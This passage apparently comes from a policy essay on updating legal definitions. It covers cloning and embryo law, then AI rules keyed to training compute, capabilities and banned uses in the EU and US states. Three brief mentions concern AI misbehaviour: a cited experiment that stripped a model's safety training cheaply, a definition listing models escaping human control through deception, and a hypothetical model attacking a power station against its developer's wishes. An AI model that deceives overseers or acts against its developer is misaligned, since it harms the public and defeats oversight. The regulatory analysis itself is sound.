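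The government initially decided against changing the law. Kay Patterson, a senator and former health minister, then introduced a bill based on the review, and the parties gave their members a free vote. The Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to 32 in November 2006, and the lower house followed in December. The review gave supporters of a change a detailed proposal and public evidence, although it did not compel Parliament to act.

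The next review, in 2011, had less effect. Ghinea and colleagues report that it attracted far fewer submissions and that the government did not implement its recommendations. There has been no formal review since. When an Australian laboratory made iBlastoids in 2020, the licensing committee had to classify them under a definition from 2006.

Supporters of the present law argue that it has kept public trust and allowed ethical research for over 20 years, which is a good reason not to reopen it casually. But Ghinea and colleagues point out that the last surveys to measure Australians' attitudes to embryo research directly are more than ten years old. A fixed timetable produced one review just before nuclear transfer became a political issue in Australia and another about a decade before embryo models did. Requiring a review whenever the regulator meets something the law's drafters did not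 foresee would have worked better for embryo models.

### Expiry dates in California, Louisiana and Rhode Island

California's 1997 cloning ban was due to expire on 1 January 2003. In January 2002, an expert committee requested by the legislature recommended a permanent ban on cloning children, and the legislature replaced the law that year. According to The New Atlantis, the new version also covered the creation of a fetus "substantially genetically identical" to someone already born, and let the state's health department update the description of prohibited procedures. The legislature thus used the expiry date to repair the definition, as supporters of such dates would hope.

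Louisiana banned the cloning of children in 1999, but the ban expired in 2003 and the legislature did not renew it. In 2008 the state barred public funding for nuclear transfer, but that did not restrict private clinics.

Rhode Island passed its cloning ban in July 1998 and renewed it in 2002, a year before it was due to expire. The ban then lapsed in July 2010. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Health and Safety* (2013), as first introduced, would have backdated a new ban to the day after the lapse, though this could not have stopped anyone from cloning a child in the meantime. The legislature restored the ban in July 2013.

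The legislators who restored the ban still did not extend it to reprogrammed cells, although the mouse experiments of 2009 had given them a reason to update the definition. They also set another expiry date. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sunset clause* ended the prohibition on 7 July 2017, and its official history lists no later amendment. Counsel Stack's *Cloning of human beings prohibited*, a 2026 copy of the statute, still includes the ban, with its expiry date beside it.

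A hasty reader could therefore think that cloning a child is illegal in Rhode Island, but *Defending Life* (2021), a guide from the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, lists it as a state that allows this. There is no sign that the legislature debated whether to legalise cloning. It would have had to vote to repeal an ordinary ban, but this one ended because nobody acted.

### Delegation to an agency in the United States

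A legislature can instead let an agency change the definition, since an agency can usually act faster. But a regulation has less democratic legitimacy than a statute and is easier to challenge in court, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Congress can also write a general definition itself and let an agency fill in the details, though the agency generally cannot override the statute.

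From 1984, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference after the case that established it. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still consider an agency's views, but cannot accept its interpretation merely because the statute's wording allows it.

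The ruling affects agencies' implied powers more than their explicit ones. If a federal law banned "human cloning" without defining it, and an agency decided that this included growing a child from reprogrammed cells, a court would now decide whether the agency was right. If the law instead banned nuclear transfer "and any similar procedure that the agency designates by regulation", the court would ask only whether the agency had stayed within that power and given adequate reasons. *Loper Bright* expressly recognises that Congress can give agencies such discretion.

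Explicit delegation can work even in criminal law. Congress lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug that poses an imminent danger to public safety, and the Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The Court reasoned that Congress had limited the Attorney General's discretion by specifying what he must consider before imposing a ban.

A further obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The doctrine seems to weaken the Food and Drug Administration's claim that existing statutes already let it control human cloning, because cloning is politically important and those statutes do not mention it. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the same agency could not regulate tobacco as a drug, partly because Congress had never clearly given it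 that power.

Agencies can also be slow, and they can lose in court for reasons unrelated to these doctrines. Both happened to the US Agriculture Department with its plant-pest rule. European legislators have avoided part of this problem by stating in advance what evidence the Commission needs before it changes the limits for gene-edited plants.

### Speed, certainty, legitimacy and lobbying

The chemical weapons clause and the laser protocol can apply to a new method on the day someone invents it. Every other approach requires someone to act. Adding Novichoks to a schedule took 27 months, even after a death and under a simplified amendment procedure. Australia's first review led to a new law four years after the original one. The American plant rules show that an agency may not be faster than a legislature, though in principle it should be.

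Lists give the most certainty, at least to people trained in chemistry. Kelle notes that officials without that training may struggle to tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family. A purpose clause gives companies less certainty, although an ordinary manufacturer with a plausible use and sensible quantities has little to fear from the Convention's. An expiry date is precise, but people cannot tell years ahead whether the legislature will renew the law.

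Australia's free vote gave its 2006 amendments unusually strong legitimacy. An expiring law also needs a vote to be renewed, but not to lapse, so a ban can end without any legislator having to defend the result. Regulators are less directly accountable to voters, and their changes are easier to defend if the legislature has given them a goal.

Reopening a definition gives lobbyists a chance to influence it. This can be useful, because companies know things that officials do not. Before the Novichok vote, for example, the US Commerce Department asked businesses how the proposed listings would affect them. An expiry date helps a law's opponents, because they can end the law by delaying its renewal instead of having to win a vote to repeal it. A purpose clause gives lobbyists less to rewrite, but governments can still press for a broad reading of its exceptions, as they did in the 19-year argument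 over law enforcement.

### How long amendments took

The delays below depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from the book that published the structures of Novichoks, rather than from the Salisbury attack, would add about nine years. A delay also matters less if the old law already restricted the new method. The table includes one gap that remained open, because counting only closed gaps would make lawmakers seem faster than they are.

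| New method or use | Change in the law | Delay | Did the old law restrict it in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from an adult cell, announced February 1997 | New British definition of an embryo in effect, October 2009 | 12 years 7 months | Yes, as the highest court eventually read it |
| Human nucleus in a cow's egg, announced 1998 | California adds nonhuman eggs, 2002 | About 4 years | Not under California's cloning ban |
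| Gene editing with CRISPR, published June 2012 | New EU rules on edited plants apply, July 2028 | 16 years | Yes, more strictly than the new rules |
| Aerosol used in the Moscow theatre siege, October 2002 | Convention members clarify "law enforcement", December 2021 | 19 years 2 months | Disputed |
| Novichok attack in Salisbury, March 2018 | New chemical schedule in effect, June 2020 | 2 years 3 months | Yes, but governments did not have to declare the agents |
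| iBlastoids reported to Australia's regulator, June 2020 | No amendment by July 2025 | More than 5 years | Yes, because the regulator classed them as embryos |

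## AI rules keyed to training compute

Legislators who wanted to regulate the most advanced AI models before anyone had built them needed a test that developers could apply in advance. Most chose training compute, which describes how a model is made, as a proxy for what it can do.

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. AI rules mostly use thresholds of 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times the compute.

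### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that the training process adjusts. Developers divide the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual estimate for a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token:

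training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training a model with 405 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta released models of roughly these two sizes in 2024.

| Threshold | Where it applies | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
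|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Above | Above |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Below | Above |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York and Illinois; the US order of 2023 | Below | Below |

The smaller model would cross the 10²⁵ threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The larger one would need about 41 trillion tokens to cross 10²⁶.

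The European Commission's guidelines include similar examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, as the formula predicts. A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the chips' running time by their speed. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their maximum speed.

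The formula covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It omits later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good answers. It also omits experiments, abandoned runs, and the compute used by other models to generate training text or grade answers. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula overestimates compute unless the developer counts only the parameters in use.

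*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for the same model unless the law specifies what to count.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Running at full speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning 2025) relies on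 an estimate that the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. By that estimate, no known model that year reached the main threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The final classification therefore depends on what the model can do, and the threshold determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the argument.

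Providers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a model be recalled from the market (European Commission, 2025), but this power does not depend on a particular amount of compute.

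The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP to help identify general-purpose models. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission first proposed 10²² and raised the figure after a public consultation. The Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". To count as general-purpose, a model should also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that 10²³ FLOP is typical for models with a billion parameters and a large dataset. By the formula, a model of that size would reach 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

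Three American states set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than this amount. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law also applies to a developer who has begun training a model and intends to cross the threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

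The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. It prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Developers can therefore comply with this prohibition by filing and paying. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses the 10²⁶ threshold and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

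All of these rules use compute to trigger duties, and none bans a training run because of its size. An early draft of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Compute helped determine whose models the prohibition covered, but whether a developer could release a particular model depended on its risks. The amended Act does not contain this prohibition.

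### Proposals to ban large training runs

Some researchers and campaigners want to ban training runs that exceed a set amount of compute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a worldwide cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty with a lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

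The two caps differ a thousandfold because they have different purposes. Aguirre's cap would have allowed models larger than any known at the time. MIRI wanted to stop progress towards more capable systems while letting people keep using existing ones, so its cap is below the compute of many existing models. MIRI's treaty would ban training the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, though the model is too small for the EU to presume systemic risk. The draft treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training methods, since a fixed cap prevents less as methods improve.

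Other proposals focus on enforcement. Ansari describes the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Ramiah and colleagues, which would register AI chips, license their use, and build in a limit that halts a run automatically. A proposal by Scholefield and colleagues is closer to existing law. It would use compute to identify the projects that need oversight and let inspectors pause those they judged too dangerous.

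Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chip makers would need 18 months to four years to build reliable meters into their chips, and it would take another four years for enough of those chips to come into use. Until then, inspectors would depend on records, power use and visits to data centres.

Errors in counting compute matter more under a ban than under a reporting rule. A developer slightly above a reporting threshold has to write some documents, but one slightly above a cap has to abandon the project or train a smaller model. A cap therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to split a run between data centres, leave part of the work out of the total, or find a method that gets the same result with fewer operations. A treaty that capped compute would have to define "training" more strictly than current laws do.

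### Why regulators chose compute

Supporters of compute thresholds first set out their case in detail in 2024. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, for example, argued for using compute as an initial filter to decide which models need closer examination. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the main reasons. Training a model requires compute, and more of it generally produces a better model. Developers can estimate the amount before they start, and others can check it afterwards. Since large runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also leaves out universities and small companies.

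As developers increase training compute, a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly, but specific abilities can appear suddenly. The article cites early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator who knows how much compute a developer plans to use therefore cannot predict exactly what the model will be able to do. This is a reason to test the largest models, where new abilities may appear first.

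Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that if regulators replaced compute thresholds with tests for dangerous abilities, every developer would have to run expensive tests, including many whose models plainly pose no such danger. The number of users, another possible criterion, is known only after release, when it may be too late. The essay accepts that compute is a crude measure, and would base any restriction on test results.

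So far, outsiders can check training compute only to a limited extent. Large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, and cloud companies already record both for billing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training on a computing cluster with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work. The EU relies on developers' own figures, as the American order did, and has no independent technical means of verifying them. According to the essay in Transformer, a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That may be true of a public company facing a fine, but it is less reassuring for a secret government project under a treaty.

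### More efficient training

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. Other estimates are closer to threefold.

Suppose that a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a cautious legislature sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. If the compute needed for the ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time before the margin is gone is:

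log 10 / log *r*

If the compute needed for the ability falls threefold each year, a developer could build a model with it and stay below the threshold after about 2.1 years. The margin would last 2.5 years at the slower rate and one year if the compute needed fell tenfold annually.

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a developer three years later would need only about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 1/27 as much, to match a model that had needed 10²⁵. The 70-billion-parameter model, trained with the methods of late 2026, would be equivalent to one that used 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, but it would still be below the EU threshold.

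These rates are averages for general performance at pretraining, and the compute needed for a particular ability may fall faster or more slowly. If pretraining efficiency were the only problem, legislators could lower the threshold on a schedule. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, made this point in a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, but argued that changes in the training process are a harder problem, because an operation at one stage may now add far more ability than an operation at another.

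### Reinforcement learning, run-time reasoning and distillation

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from the same model and had extra training of this kind. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than a tenth of the original compute, though OpenAI has not published the figure. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

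The American state laws and the EU's rules count reinforcement learning, but they give each operation the same weight. If reinforcement learning added a tenth to the 405-billion-parameter model's compute, the total would rise only from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however much the model's abilities improved. Epoch AI also points out that the rules generally leave out the compute used to train reward models, the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. The compute that developers used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025. As its share of the total grows, it will push more developers over the thresholds, but equal weighting will still understate the effect of the most productive operations.

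A model can also do better by using more compute after training, either to reason for longer or to produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the American order and the EU's threshold both ignore this run-time compute. In one illustration, a result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts. A model below the thresholds could therefore reach abilities that they were meant to flag.

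Simply adding run-time compute to the training total would not help. A popular chatbot can use more compute answering questions than its developer used to train it, so the total would partly measure how many customers it had. A regulator would have to limit or record the compute used for a single task, and often a user, rather than the developer, decides that amount. Epoch AI notes that giving a model tools, such as web search or a coding environment, also improves its results with no extra training compute.

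In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% as much training compute. A student's training compute can be below a legal threshold even if its teacher's is well above it.

The EU and New York have addressed distillation differently. The EU's guidelines count the original model's compute towards a distilled version, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York removed this provision in 2026, when it rewrote the definition to match California's.

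The three state laws now count training that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". This wording covers fine-tuning, but a student model trained from scratch on another model's answers is arguably a new model. If the teacher model used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the student used 6 × 10²⁴, the laws would probably cover only the teacher. New York's legislature had written a clause for this case but dropped it to make the law simpler and more consistent with California's.

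### A forecast for 2028 and the count in 2026

Larger budgets push more models above a fixed threshold, even as better methods let capable models stay below it. Kumar and Manning estimated in April 2025 how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

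| | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Another forecast used a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a number. But a developer would find it harder to know in advance whether the rule applied, because a competitor's larger run could raise the threshold during training.

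The forecast does not give the number of models that any one law will cover. Some models above 10²⁵ FLOP are not sold in Europe, and others may generate only images or video and so not count as general-purpose. But the database behind the forecast omits many less notable models, and the EU rules can also cover companies that modify someone else's model.

The available figures for 2026 are too weak to test the forecast. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a secondhand report, says Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in May, and that the number had more than doubled. Kumar and Manning put the number at about 30 a year earlier, also using Epoch AI's data, so the two counts must differ in what they include. Steady growth from 30 to their median forecast would give about 50 by May 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming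 test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. This is consistent with the forecast but too imprecise to confirm it. Many leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so any count also depends on estimates.

### How a threshold can cover too many models and too few

If a law has two aims, a fixed compute threshold can be too low for one and too high for the other, so that it covers too many models and still misses dangerous ones. SB 53 is meant both to find models that could be dangerous and to single out the few most advanced developers. Its introductory findings refer to "serious risks and harms from the very most advanced" systems and to the wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

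Changes in compute budgets and efficiency make these aims conflict. Kumar and Manning cite four- to fivefold annual growth in the compute used to train the largest models. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year from Gemini Ultra's level in late 2023, the largest training run would reach about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP three years later. The table compares three possible thresholds under these assumptions.

| Aim of the threshold | End of 2023 | End of 2026 |
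|---|---|---|
| Keep the number in the EU's law | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest | 5 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Cover every model as capable as one that used 10²⁵ in 2023 | 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

In 2023 one threshold could roughly serve all three purposes, but three years later the second and third need thresholds more than a thousandfold apart. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover many models well behind the most advanced, and miss models trained with less compute that are as capable as those it was meant to cover. Raising it would reduce the first error but increase the second, and lowering it would do the opposite. A threshold set relative to the largest training run has the same weakness, because it rises with that run even if older models' abilities are still dangerous.

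Even when a law has a single aim, a compute threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, because models trained with equal compute are not equally capable. If the aim is to find models that could help someone make a weapon, the threshold may cover a large model that is useless for this because it was trained on poor data, and miss a small, dangerous model distilled from a highly capable one. No threshold can prevent this, so a law would need a second test, such as SB 1047's clause on models with comparable performance.

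The state laws reserve most duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, which reduces the burden on small companies without changing the compute threshold. New York's 2026 amendment adopted this revenue test in place of one based on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the revenue test does not extend the laws to capable models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in the findings of SB 53, which state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become catastrophically dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

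### Who can change the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its compute threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, and either can extend that period by three months. The Act sets no formula or deadline for changes. It also doesn't require the Commission to publish a scientific report first, as it must before changing the limits for gene-edited plants, so the Commission has more discretion over whether and when to change the threshold.

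*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically, according to Ansari. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. EU legislators amended other parts of the AI Act that year, but the threshold in Article 51 was still 10²⁵ FLOP as of 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk.

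Pressure to update thresholds is likely to push them upwards. A company with an unremarkable model above the threshold knows it has extra duties and can lobby against them. If a dangerous model is below the threshold, its developer has no reason to complain, and the regulator may not know the model exists. Raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ would save work for companies and officials, but it would still leave out dangerous models that are small and efficient.

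In California, only the legislature can change the definition. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could check. According to the California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents. The same amendments removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

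New York's regulator must include any recommended updates in its annual reports from 2028, and Illinois's regulator must do the same from 2029. If the compute needed for a given ability continues to fall threefold a year, by 2029 it could be a ninth of its level at the start of 2027.

No authority appears to have used any of these procedures to change a compute threshold already in law. The Commission raised its figure from 10²² to 10²³ before it published its guidelines, and the United States revoked its whole order. New York rewrote much of its definition before the RAISE Act took effect, but kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

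## AI rules keyed to capabilities, uses and effects

Because compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, some lawmakers have tried to describe the dangerous abilities themselves. Others regulate what people do with AI, whatever model they use. Both kinds of law also have to define "AI system", or they will cover ordinary software. The EU's AI Act does all three in separate provisions that people often confuse. Its list of banned practices, for example, applies to crude and advanced systems alike.

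### Dangerous abilities in the 2023 US order

President Biden's order of October 2023, best known for its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, also defined models of concern by their abilities. The definition, quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, describes a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

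The definition covered a model if someone could easily modify it to show these abilities, even if the developer had added safeguards. Safeguards can be cheap to remove from a model that anyone can download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model for less than $200 of computing.

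The minimum number of parameters undermined this careful drafting because the drafters joined it to the list of abilities with "and". A small model distilled from a dangerous one could have had every ability on the list and still been outside the definition.

The order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for the reporting duty and used the compute threshold until it did. President Trump revoked the order before the department had finished, so the threshold was the only test developers had to apply, and nobody found out how well the description worked.

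### "High-impact capabilities" in the AI Act

The AI Act's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities". As Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the Act defines this phrase by comparison with the most advanced models, not by a fixed figure. A provider above the threshold can therefore escape the duties by showing that its model is less capable than those models.

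A definition that compares models with one another never needs updating, but it ranks them without measuring how dangerous they are. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2027, even if better models have overtaken it and its provider can argue that the definition no longer covers it. Maldonado prefers a definition based on abilities relevant to the risks, with a federal standards body writing and regularly revising it.

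Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the Commission's decisions on models below the threshold, covering how a model was made, what it can do and how widely it has spread. The Commission looks at the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and the results of benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's performance. It also looks at the number of users, and presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. This mix of criteria lets the Commission deal with unexpected cases, but a provider cannot work out in advance how the Commission will decide.

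### SB 1047 and the models of 2026

The California Senate's version of SB 1047, passed in May 2024, dealt more precisely with the problem of compute thresholds going out of date. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well, on commonly used benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations "in 2024". Because the comparison was fixed to 2024, the compute needed to meet this second test would fall as training methods improved, without an amendment.

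According to Maldonado, the first model to exceed 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The clause therefore required comparison with a kind of 2024 model that did not exist, which its drafters could not have foreseen, and a court would have had to estimate how such a model would have performed. This would hardly matter for a model far ahead of anything from 2024, but a developer whose model was near the threshold would have had no reliable way of telling whether the clause covered it.

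Companies and other critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version replaced the performance clause with a $100 million cost threshold. A company that spent less knew it was exempt, unless it had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model.

In 2024 the cost floor changed nothing, because 10²⁶ operations cost more than $100 million anyway. Its effect would have grown as computing became cheaper. Suppose that 10²⁶ operations had cost exactly $100 million, that the price fell by 30% a year, and that the compute needed for a given performance fell threefold a year. After three years, $100 million would have bought this many operations:

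10²⁶ / 0.7³ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁶

With that year's methods, those operations would have achieved what took 27 times as many, or about 8 × 10²⁷, in 2024. A developer could have reached that level while staying under the floor. The final bill let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure.

Evidence from December 2026 favours the performance clause that California dropped. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far less. Some of these models advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. California's SB 53, which followed the vetoed bill, has no performance clause. If the legal total for these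 models, which includes later training, is also below 10²⁶ operations, some of the most capable models in the world are not "frontier models" under California law, although the May 2024 draft would have covered them.

### Practices banned by Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. The version adopted in 2024 lists eight banned practices, including manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime, and "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people's behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

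These bans do not depend on compute or on a model's general ability, so better training methods cannot make them obsolete. However, because of how they are worded, some would cover a new method better than others.

The manipulation ban is the broadest. It applies if a system has the "objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour. A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying the distortion was unintended, and a regulator who can prove intent can act before anyone's behaviour changes. However, the ban applies only if the system has caused harm or is reasonably likely to.

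The ban on building face databases depends on the technique used. It covers systems that gather facial images from the internet or security cameras by "untargeted scraping". It would not cover a company that obtained the same photographs under a contract with a social network, although data protection law might still stop the company.

Article 5 also bans inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. Under that reading, the ban doesn't cover an employer who analyses the words of staff emails for signs of anger, even if this leads to the same conclusion more accurately than biometric data would.

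The police may not use facial recognition to identify people in public places in "real time", except for listed purposes such as searching for a missing person. The definition of "real time" includes short delays so that nobody can evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. A search of last week's recordings falls under separate, less strict rules.

Bans on uses have a larger gap, because some AI systems have no set use. The Commission's April 2021 draft of the Act sorted systems by their intended purpose, such as hiring or marking exams. This didn't fit models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, because their purpose depends on who uses them. In December 2023 the Council and Parliament therefore agreed to add rules for general-purpose models, including the test of high-impact capabilities. These rules have applied since August 2025.

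A ban on uses also applies too late if the danger begins before anyone uses the system. It could punish someone who directed a model to attack a power station, but if a model did so during testing, against its developer's wishes, the attack would be harder to classify as a prohibited use.

California's SB 53 combines the approaches. It uses compute to decide which models it covers, but the plans and reports it requires are about "catastrophic risk", which Counsel Stack's copy of the statute defines by harm. The term means a foreseeable risk that the developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are easy to apply after a disaster, but the developer has to estimate the harm beforehand.

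### How the AI Act lost its list of techniques

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software developed with one or more of the techniques in an annex. The annex listed machine learning, approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems, and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation. The proposal would have let the Commission update the list by delegated act.

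The list was meant to provide certainty, but its third entry covered methods that offices had used for decades. A company that used a standard statistical formula to sort job applications would have been running a high-risk AI system. The list could also have become too narrow, since it would not have covered a new technique until the Commission added it.

In their common position of December 2022, the member governments removed the annex and the statistical entry to draw a clearer line between AI and simpler software. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a definition close to the OECD's, which names no technique. The final Act follows this approach, defining an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. According to recital 12, in the Act's preamble, the definition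 should provide legal certainty, match international usage, and leave room for rapid technical change.

The table compares the two versions. Its entries for the final Act follow Commission guidelines from February 2025, which do not bind the courts.
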